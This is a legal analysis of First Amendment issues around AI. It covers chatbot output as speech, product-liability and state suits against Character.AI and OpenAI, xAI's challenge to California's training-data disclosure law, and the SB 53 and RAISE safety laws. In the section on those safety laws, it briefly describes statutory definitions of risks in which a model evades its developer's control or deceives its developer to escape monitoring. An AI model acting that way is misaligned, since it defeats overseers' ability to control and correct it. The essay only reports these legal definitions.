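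*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) went further in one respect, because the material, obscene films, was itself unprotected. The Court held that Georgia could not punish Robert Stanley for having the films at home, partly because people have a right to receive information and ideas. Two years later, in *United States v. Reidel*, it refused to extend this right to a man who sold obscene material by post. A developer is in some ways closer to the seller than to Stanley, since it wants to use its customers' rights to protect its own business.

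Listeners' First Amendment claims can also fail. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, but the government refused to let him into the country. The Court accepted that the professors had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but upheld the refusal because the government had given a legitimate reason, namely that Mandel had broken the conditions of an earlier visit.

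In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), consumers challenged Virginia's ban on pharmacists advertising prescription drug prices, and the Supreme Court agreed that they had a right to the information. Justice Blackmun wrote that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker", and that where one exists, the First Amendment protects both the source and the recipients. Some Virginia pharmacists wanted to advertise, but scholars disagree about whether a chatbot conversation has a willing speaker.

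Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, build the best-known defence of AI output on these cases. They think a developer may well have speech rights in its model's answers, but worry that this argument proves too much, since a company also influences what it says by hiring and firing people. The users' claim seems stronger to them. If the First Amendment exists to help citizens govern themselves and find the truth, it has to protect people who weigh ideas as well as those who produce them. Courts have already protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the audience's sake. Volokh and colleagues see no reason to protect a chatbot's answers less, since readers can learn at least as much from them.

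Volokh and colleagues also point out that dead people generally have no constitutional rights, yet a state could not ban the works of Aristotle or Machiavelli. They imagine a state that restricts AI output about abortion or criticism of the government. Such a law would keep arguments from voters regardless of who or what composed them. They also compare writing with AI to filming the police. A camera is not a person, but several appeals courts protect filming the police because the footage lets people tell others what happened.

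The argument is most convincing when a government is trying to control what adults can learn, and less convincing for Sewell's conversations. Children have First Amendment rights, but the Supreme Court has long allowed states to keep from them sexually explicit material that adults may buy. The right to receive an answer also does not by itself give a company a right to disguise the answer's source. Garcia complained that Characters "insist that they are real people", the kind of deception that consumer law punishes in other businesses.

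### Speech that nobody meant

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, reaches the opposite conclusion in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). In his view, a model's answer is not protected speech because it is not a communication from someone who has First Amendment rights. The model has no rights. Its developer has rights but is not communicating, because it built a system that can produce almost any statement, including many that its staff would find false or repellent. The user communicates through the prompt but does not write the answer. Salib argues that outputs therefore get only the weaker protection that the law gives to activities that make speech easier. He thinks this is desirable because strict scrutiny could stop governments from regulating models that help people commit mass murder.

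Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy propose a narrower test in *Speech Certainty* (2025). They argue that speech is only speech if the speaker knows what he is saying when he says it. Nobody had to state this requirement before, because every speaker met it. A programmer who writes ordinary code can work out what it will do, they argue, but the creator of a machine-learning system can never be certain of its output, so that output is not the creator's speech. Their test would also affect social media feeds and modern search engines, which use machine learning too.

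Volokh and colleagues respond to an older version of these arguments, made by the law professor Dan Burk. He compared AI text to patterns in clouds or the sound of a seashell, in which people find meaning that nobody put there. They reply that clouds have no designer, whereas developers build and refine models to produce sentences that people understand. This answers Burk's comparison but not Salib's argument. Salib accepts that developers intend the model to write something intelligible, but denies that they are saying whatever it happens to write.

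The *Peking Review* case is difficult for Salib, because the magazine came from a foreign government with no clear First Amendment rights, and yet Lamont won. Salib can respond that the right to listen is a real but lesser right, or that a human being in Beijing was at least trying to persuade Lamont of something. The second response gives up part of his definition, because it requires a human author instead of a rights-holder. Austin and Levy have no trouble with the actual case, because the author knew exactly what the magazine contained. But if the Chinese government had translated it by machine and mailed it unread, nobody would have known the precise English words, and it would be strange if American officials could then seize it.

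The example of a dead author supports Volokh and colleagues less than it appears to. Machiavelli knew what he was writing, so *The Prince* meets Austin and Levy's test, and the living publisher who reprints it has First Amendment rights of its own, which meets Salib's requirement. The example shows that a text can stay protected after its author loses his rights, but not that a text with no author would be protected.

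Search results are the hardest case for Austin and Levy's theory. In *Zhang v. Baidu.com* (2014), a federal judge in New York held that Baidu, a Chinese search engine, had a First Amendment right to leave articles by pro-democracy writers out of its results. Under their theory, Baidu could lose that protection by switching from fixed rules to a machine-learning system with the same political aim, unless its staff knew which articles the system would exclude. Salib's theory fits a list of links better, since each link leads to a page that somebody wrote. An AI-written summary above the links is harder to classify, because it paraphrases those pages in sentences no person has seen.

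A ban on AI output critical of the governor would probably fail even under Salib's weaker protection, because intermediate scrutiny generally requires an interest unrelated to suppressing expression. The choice of approach would matter much more for a rule that models must pass a safety test or refuse dangerous requests. Such a rule would probably face intermediate scrutiny under Salib's approach, but could face strict scrutiny under that of Volokh and colleagues.

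### Chatbots as defective products

A plaintiff can also try to avoid the speech question by suing over the design. American law holds manufacturers responsible for defective products, in many cases without proof of carelessness, but courts have usually refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones were safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply product liability to the book's contents. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass.

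Conway adopted this division. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". Her main example was a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver said the company's app had distracted the driver. He sued over how the app worked, and the judge in that case accepted that it was a product.

Some of Garcia's complaints are clearly about the app's design. The app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and did not let them exclude indecent content. A jury could consider these complaints without judging anything a Character wrote. Her complaint about human mannerisms is mixed, because the dots that appear while a Character is "typing" are part of the interface, but a claim to be human is a statement. Her complaint that a Character encouraged Sewell to come home is about what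 the Character wrote.

Conway reasoned that these harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". If that were enough, every harmful sentence could become a design defect, because a developer designs the whole model. A plaintiff who says that a chatbot should have had better suicide safeguards usually means that it should have given a different answer. By the same logic, the family in *McCollum* could have argued that the record was defective because of its lyrics. Courts can separate design defects from content only if they ask whether the plaintiff could describe the defect without referring to what the output said.

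This question works fairly well for the hard examples. A state could ban a foreign leaflet or a reprint of Machiavelli because the ink was poisonous, but not because it considered the argument harmful. The state could more easily regulate how a search engine protects users' passwords than how it ranks articles about abortion. The question works less well for an answer that a patient uses as a tool, such as a drug dose calculated from her weight, which is more like an aeronautical chart than an opinion.

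Some people oppose product liability for reasons other than free speech. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who thinks strict liability would discourage companies from deploying systems that do more good than harm. The injuries are visible in court, while the benefits go mostly unnoticed.

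### The suits against OpenAI

Most of the later cases concern OpenAI's ChatGPT, and judges have so far decided little about speech. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Legal experts told the *Daily Journal* that the case could hinge on First Amendment protection. But OpenAI's answer that November stressed causation. The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). If OpenAI wins on causation, the court won't need to decide whether ChatGPT's output is speech.

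In one of two California rulings on 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a suit by the family of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. The dispute was about whether the federal case could continue alongside one in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

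In the other case, a woman said that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her, and Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May. The order, described in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), involves listeners' rights more directly than most damages suits do, because it cut one person off from every answer, including harmless ones. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, but a short order against one named man is much easier to justify than a ban on a whole class of people.

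Lawsuits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University could produce the ruling on speech that *Garcia* did not. A widow and other plaintiffs say that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The widow replies that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motions yet.

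These facts differ from Sewell's in ways that could help OpenAI. Its argument about factual information fits the precedents on books better than Character Technologies' comparisons did, since a library can also give a criminal accurate facts. The deaths also resulted from the gunman's own decision, not directly from the answers. The plaintiffs have a better case if they can prove that the model encouraged him or knowingly helped him, because the separate law on aiding crimes would then apply.

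State governments have joined private plaintiffs in suing, and rely mostly on consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. OpenAI's side tried to have the case heard in federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits that share long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas has sued too.

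States can avoid much of the argument about output by suing under consumer protection law. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for children and knew that it was not, the false statement is in the company's own marketing. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so a state could win such a claim even if every answer ChatGPT gives is fully protected speech. Texas also claims that the answers themselves are harmful, and this argument would not work for that claim.

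Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe* that Florida now wants more than damages or honest advertising. In late September, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT. The ban for minors would block every use, including homework help, which invites a challenge based on listeners' rights. OpenAI could challenge the limit on new models as a prior restraint, because it would take effect before those models had produced any output. Florida's best reply is that training a model is conduct, even if the finished model's output is speech.

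## California's training-data law: a duty to publish facts

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content. Unlike the restrictions Florida wants to place on OpenAI, it does not limit which models a developer may build or who may use them. The developer's own staff write the summary, so nobody can argue that it is not speech, as Garcia argued about a chatbot's output. The dispute is about how good a reason the state needs to require it.

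### What developers have to publish

California enacted the law in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state, even if the system is free. According to the newsletter Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), retraining or fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it works. The developer must post a summary of the training data before releasing the update. The law applies to systems released since January 2022. It sets no minimum company size and has no general exemption for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A student who fine-tunes one and puts it online could have to publish a summary.

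The summary must cover at least twelve topics. The developer must name the sources or owners of its datasets, describe the types of data in them, give their approximate size, and explain how they further the system's intended purpose. It must disclose whether copyright, trademark or patent law protects any of the material, whether it bought or licensed the datasets, and whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of customers without identifying anyone. It must also state when it collected the data, when it first used them, whether it cleaned or altered them and why, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

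AB 2013 exempts systems that serve only to protect security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft in US airspace, and national security or military systems available only to a federal entity. It contains no penalty of its own. An Assembly committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to monitor compliance.

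The summaries posted so far are general. OpenAI's lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to about 2018. xAI's also names broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material. An illustrator who wonders whether xAI trained its chatbot, Grok, on her drawings may find a data source and a period to investigate, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

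### xAI's case against the law

On 29 December 2025, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law. The company posted a training-data summary the next day as a precaution, and in January it asked for a preliminary injunction in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It said that the summary revealed no trade secrets but that California might find it inadequate. In practice, xAI wanted an order that would stop the state from demanding more.

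xAI's lawyers argued for strict scrutiny, citing *NIFLA* and *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). In *Riley*, the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charity. The case seems to help xAI because the required disclosure was a plain fact about money, but the Court's reasoning depended on the fundraisers' appeals being bound up with fully protected speech about the charity's cause. A summary on a company's website does not interrupt such an appeal.

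The company also accused California of viewpoint discrimination, arguing that the exemptions treat training data for aviation or military systems as important enough to keep secret, but not training data for a model that writes fiction. This argument is weak because a developer of aircraft software is exempt whatever its opinions. The company's argument about bias was more serious. A legislative analysis described the law as a way to "identify and mitigate biases" and included a complaint about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". If California made companies reveal their data in order to push their models towards its own views, *Moody* would count against the law.

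xAI argued that the law would fail even a milder test because a list of datasets means little to most consumers but is very useful to competitors. Consumers care about how well a model performs, the company said, and it already publishes "model cards" with test results, including tests for political bias. It also objected that the law covers models released since 2022 that few people still use.

### Judge Bernal's reasoning

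Judge Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, he first decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, so strict scrutiny did not apply. Commercial speech usually proposes a sale, which a list of datasets does not do, but the Ninth Circuit has also treated some compelled disclosures as commercial because they inform people about an "actual or potential" transaction. Bernal thought the AB 2013 summaries did this too, because people could use them to choose between Grok and ChatGPT or to decide whether to rely on an answer from either.

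Bernal then rejected the claim that California was trying to steer what models say. The complaint about data "riddled" with bias came from the California Labor Federation, a union body that supported the bill, not from a legislator. The statute doesn't require developers to change their data. Bernal saw "nothing political" in a consumer wanting to know whether a model had trained on particular medical data. Others might use the summaries to avoid models they consider slanted, but he thought they were entitled to, and he was right that pressure from customers is not censorship. The phrase about identifying and mitigating biases is harder to dismiss if it states the legislature's own aim, but the laws in *Moody* overrode companies' choices, while AB 2013 only requires companies to describe theirs.

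Bernal wrote that he "might be inclined" to find that the law met the *Zauderer* standard for commercial speech, since the required disclosures seemed factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. But he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test, because the Supreme Court has made little use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. In *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010), a case about lawyers who advertise help with debts, the Court had noted that it once used *Central Hudson* for advertising that was unlikely to mislead. Bernal thought training-data summaries were even further from the lawyer's advertisement in *Zauderer*.

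Under *Central Hudson*, the judge said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he left open whether evidence would show that they help very little, or that a less extensive law could have achieved California's aim. He also said that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a substantial interest, though the state might prove that it had other reasons. He therefore saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but not the likelihood of success required for an injunction.

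This last step is the weakest part of the ruling. Bernal thought there was too little evidence to tell whether California could justify its law, as *Central Hudson* requires, but he counted that uncertainty against xAI. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), about a federal law on online material harmful to minors, the Supreme Court reasoned that when the government bears the burden of proof at trial, it also bears it at the injunction stage. That case involved strict scrutiny, but the reasoning seems to apply to any test that requires the government to justify its law.

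The vagueness claim also failed. xAI had argued that it could not tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal replied that the statute follows the phrase with a precise list of topics, and that xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint. He thought he needed more evidence on whether the law covers only training data or everything that goes into development.

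### Advertising, product labels and the reach of *Zauderer*

The law would probably fail if the court found that the summaries are not commercial speech. On appeal, xAI has argued that commercial speech covers only speech that "does no more than propose a commercial transaction". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California together with 28 scholars and civil society groups, replies that in the case xAI quotes, the Supreme Court wrote only that commercial speech is "usually defined" that way. The group compares the summaries to ingredient lists, alcohol percentages and warnings about drug interactions. Manufacturers rarely want to publish such facts, so a definition that depended on a company's wish to sell would exclude most product warnings.

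The best precedent for California is *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). The Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that made drug companies report information about their prices, and treated the reports as commercial speech even though the companies would not have written them voluntarily. xAI argues that the case is different because the drug companies report to a state agency, which withholds trade secrets, whereas AB 2013 requires publication. It relies instead on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the same court applied strict scrutiny to a law that made social media companies report how they handle subjects such as hate speech. Those reports would have revealed a company's opinions, which a list of data sources does not normally do.

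The law both sides are arguing about may soon change. In July 2026, an application asking the Supreme Court to put *Stolfi* on hold was still pending. A separate Ninth Circuit panel heard arguments in January 2026 on whether California's climate reporting laws regulate commercial speech, as King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) describes.

If the summaries are commercial speech, the court still has to decide whether *Zauderer* applies when no one has misled customers. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology considers this settled in the Ninth Circuit by *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019). Berkeley made shops warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. The warning did not correct any false advertisement, but the court applied *Zauderer* and upheld the requirement. Other appeals courts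 have used the same test for country-of-origin labels on meat and labels on products containing mercury. District judges in California have to follow *CTIA*, so Bernal's reason for preferring *Central Hudson* is hard to defend.

The narrow reading has more support at the Supreme Court, which has upheld disclosure rules under *Zauderer* only where the government wanted to prevent deception. Justice Thomas wrote in *Moody* that the Court should reconsider *Zauderer*. In *NIFLA*, however, he wrote for a majority that said it did not question "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". Justice Kagan also cited *Zauderer* in *Moody* when she told the lower courts how to examine rules requiring platforms to explain their decisions to users, but she did not discuss the test's scope.

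Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a third reading, in which *Zauderer* is an exception to *Central Hudson*. A judge who takes this view may apply the lenient test first and turn to the stricter one if the disclosure is controversial or too burdensome. For AB 2013, the result would probably be the same as under the broad reading, since Bernal thought the summaries would likely meet the lenient test.

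| What the court decides | Test for AB 2013 | Probable result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The summaries are not commercial speech | Strict scrutiny | The law falls, at least as applied to xAI |
| They are commercial speech, but *Zauderer* covers only misleading advertising | *Central Hudson* | Uncertain, because California needs evidence that the summaries help consumers and demand no more than necessary |
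| *Zauderer* covers any factual, uncontroversial disclosure about a product | *Zauderer* | The law survives unless xAI shows an undue burden |

Even on the broad reading, the summaries would have to be uncontroversial. The Ninth Circuit has rejected cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. The state had chosen the message in those cases, whereas under AB 2013 a developer writes its own summary and may add any explanation, so it need not endorse a claim it disputes.

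The requirements to explain how the data serve the system's purpose and why the developer cleaned them are more open to challenge. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sees nothing controversial in them, which is true if engineers were deleting duplicate pages. But a company that removed texts because it considered them racist or propaganda would have to explain something much closer to an editorial decision. The intrusion would still be small, since "to improve the quality of answers" might be enough detail for a high-level summary. A court could also strike out those requirements and keep the rest of the law.

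### The appeal and the trade secrets

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in March 2026, in case No. 26-1591. Its opening brief in May called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The company made much of the burden of proof. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argued that consumer curiosity was the only interest California had put forward, and that Bernal had refused an injunction because the state might think of a better one later.

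California answered in July that facts to help people choose between models are "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The state also argued that the summaries help people see where a system's biases and limitations may come from. This gives the state a stronger interest than satisfying curiosity, but bias is also the subject that xAI says reveals the law's real purpose.

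Supporters of the law have offered the court further reasons. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology mentions parents who worry that a chatbot was trained on datasets containing child sexual abuse images, artists who want to know whether developers pay for their work, and businesses that could face legal liability for using a model. CAIDP argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against models that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done this unless the developer discloses something about its data.

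These reasons count for less if the court applies *Central Hudson*, because the Supreme Court said in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) that judges using that test may not replace the interests a state has put forward with others. The summaries may also not help much. A developer could write that it had removed harmful material, and readers could not check. California could demand more detail, but that would strengthen xAI's complaints about burden and secrecy.

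The claim about secrecy rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be such property. xAI says that the sources and size of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are valuable only while rivals do not know them, and that California offers no compensation. The company began building models in 2023, before legislators introduced the bill. Bernal found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on this claim either. California's lawyers say that the company has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In its reply brief, filed in September, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. Its own summary makes this harder to prove, because xAI says the summary reveals no secrets.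 The claim therefore depends on California requiring more detail than the summary gives.

The Knight Institute at Columbia University exists to defend free speech, yet its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports California and asks for relaxed review of laws that help accurate information about commercial products reach the public. Developers defend chatbot answers by citing the public's right to receive information, but in this case the public's interest in information favours the state.

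The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. The question is fair because the statute's twelve topics are only a minimum. California could answer that it may require facts about a product but not opinions, and only as much detail as customers can use. That answer would not settle every case, because a newspaper is also a product. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), another federal appeals court ruled that Maryland could not make newspapers publish facts about the political advertisements on their websites. If a court accepts that choosing training data is a form of editing, xAI could argue that it deserves similar protection. California would reply that Maryland's law specifically burdened political speech, while AB 2013 applies equally to models that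 write computer code and models that discuss elections.

The Ninth Circuit had published no decision by 28 November. Developers still have to post their summaries, and Bernal has paused the case in his court until the appeal ends. The Ninth Circuit could uphold his refusal without settling whether AB 2013 is constitutional, and xAI could then present evidence to Bernal on whether anyone uses the summaries.

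## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: a duty to publish safety plans

AB 2013 makes developers describe what they have already done with their data. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also make the largest developers write down what could go wrong with their models and how they intend to prevent it. The states have a stronger reason for these laws, preventing mass deaths, but the laws are harder to defend as simple factual disclosure.

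### What the two laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed RAISE in December 2025 and then secured amendments, which she signed in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law closely follows California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

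Both laws apply to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any fine-tuning. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the laws do not cover companies that only build products on someone else's model. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and might then need further legislation.

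A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE text, lists ten topics the framework must cover. These include how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company might get around oversight. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days.

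Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

"Catastrophic risk" means only a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. Risks from information that people can already find in similar form elsewhere do not count. A chatbot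 that wrongly tells one patient to stop her antidepressants is therefore outside both laws.

Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Both laws exempt these reports from public records requests. In California, they go to the Office of Emergency Services (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers*).

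| | SB 53 | RAISE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Confidential reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Filing needed before operating in the state | None | Disclosure statement, for large developers |

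California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that does not publish or report what the law requires, makes a false statement the law forbids, or does not follow its own framework. New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation, and Hochul announced a limit of $3 million for later ones.

No developer appears to have sued over either law. One likely reason is that the main developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, as New York's legislature acknowledged in its findings. A company that needed to make few changes would have little to gain from a lawsuit, and suing might make it look as if it had something to hide.

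### When a report becomes an opinion

A court reviewing a safety plan would have to decide whether it is more like a data summary or a statement of the company's views. A developer can check where its data came from, but how much danger is acceptable is a matter of judgment. Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 suggest that this distinction between fact and opinion matters a great deal.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the social media company X challenged a California law, AB 587, that made large platforms report to the attorney general twice a year on how they moderated posts. The reports had to state whether and how a platform's terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories, and how often the platform acted on such posts. The trial judge upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the reports were not commercial speech because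 they made a company take positions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". It then applied strict scrutiny, which the law probably failed. California settled and accepted a permanent injunction against the reporting rules, according to Justia's *X Alleges New York’s “Stop Hiding Hate” Act Impinges Free Speech*.

The panel did suggest, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, that a law could make platforms disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. A platform that bans racial slurs can be required to publish the ban, but it may not have to say whether slurs are "hate speech" or "extremism" under headings chosen by the state. The distinction is narrow, because a detailed policy usually reveals the company's opinion anyway.

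The other ruling, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, concerned California's children's design code, not the later law on addictive feeds. Before launching a new feature, online businesses whose services children were likely to use had to assess whether it could expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to "opine on and mitigate" that risk, and it blocked the requirement. California had stressed that the reports would stay confidential, but the court thought the First Amendment still applied. It cited *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court stopped California from requiring charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors.

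The children's code is the more worrying precedent for SB 53 and RAISE, because they also make companies identify risks, judge how serious they are and describe a remedy. The states can answer that the code turned businesses into censors, since the harm came from what children might read or watch. Assessing whether a model could break into a power grid does not require deciding which ideas are bad for people. This answer works less well for weapons, because a model gives expert-level help with a weapon by writing instructions. Even then, the developer is estimating the chance of a massacre, which is far less subjective than judging whether a video is bad for a twelve-year-old.

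### The climate ruling

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied this line of cases to companies' greenhouse gas emissions. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, business groups had asked the court to suspend two California laws. SB 253 makes companies with over $1 billion in revenue report their emissions, and SB 261 makes those with over $500 million report their climate-related financial risks. The laws cover about 1,971 and 2,675 companies respectively, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). A divided panel let California keep one part of SB 253 and found the rest of the reporting scheme probably unconstitutional.

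The part that survived covers a company's own emissions (Scope 1) and those from the energy it buys (Scope 2). Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, treated these reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's operations that matter to investors. She wrote that the figures "function like product warnings in capital markets" (quoted in WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). The rule did not require companies to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The court applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* would have been enough. It relied partly on studies that found emissions fell by roughly 7% to 8% under similar rules.

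Scope 3 covers emissions from a company's suppliers, customers and other third parties. The court held that disclosures about these emissions were too remote from the company's own business to count as commercial speech, and that requiring them probably failed strict scrutiny. Companies would have had to collect figures from others or estimate them from industry averages, so the results might not be accurate enough to justify the burden.

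SB 261 also failed, and its defects are the most relevant to AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court contrasted figures on past emissions with predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage, and objected that companies had to make value judgements about how climate change should shape their strategy. The state's lawyer had described such a risk assessment as "commercial", not political, in January, as White & Case's *California climate disclosure laws* (2026) reported, but the majority was unconvinced.

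The ruling covers only preliminary injunctions, and the lower court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If not, the whole law could be suspended. The deadline for requesting a rehearing fell around 23 November, and either side could still appeal to the Supreme Court.

The decision could help or hurt AI developers, depending on the disclosure. A developer's tests of its own model resemble Scope 1 data, because the company holds the results and its investors have good reason to care about them. A forecast of whether terrorists will misuse the model is more like the disclosures SB 261 requires. The states also have no equivalent of the emissions studies, since no AI disaster on the scale these laws describe has happened. They would probably do better to argue that the public, customers and investors need the information than to promise that publication will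 prevent a catastrophe.

### Why a New York judge upheld similar reports

X had less success in New York. The state's Stop Hiding Hate Act requires social media companies to disclose how they deal with hate speech, extremism, harassment, foreign political interference and disinformation. X sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and called the reporting provisions "a carbon copy" of California's. On 26 August 2026, Judge John Cronan dismissed the suit, rejecting the argument that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing X to disclose "highly sensitive and controversial speech" (Stempel, 2026).

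The results differed because the judges were following different courts, more than because the two laws are worded differently. Cronan sits in Manhattan, so he is bound by the Second Circuit, not the Ninth, and he followed its decision in *Volokh v. James* (2025). That case concerned another New York law, which required websites to publish a policy on complaints about "hateful conduct". According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the Second Circuit made no final ruling and first asked New York's highest court to interpret the statute. The interpretation mattered because a duty to publish whatever policy a site already has is much easier to defend than a duty to adopt the state's definition of hate.

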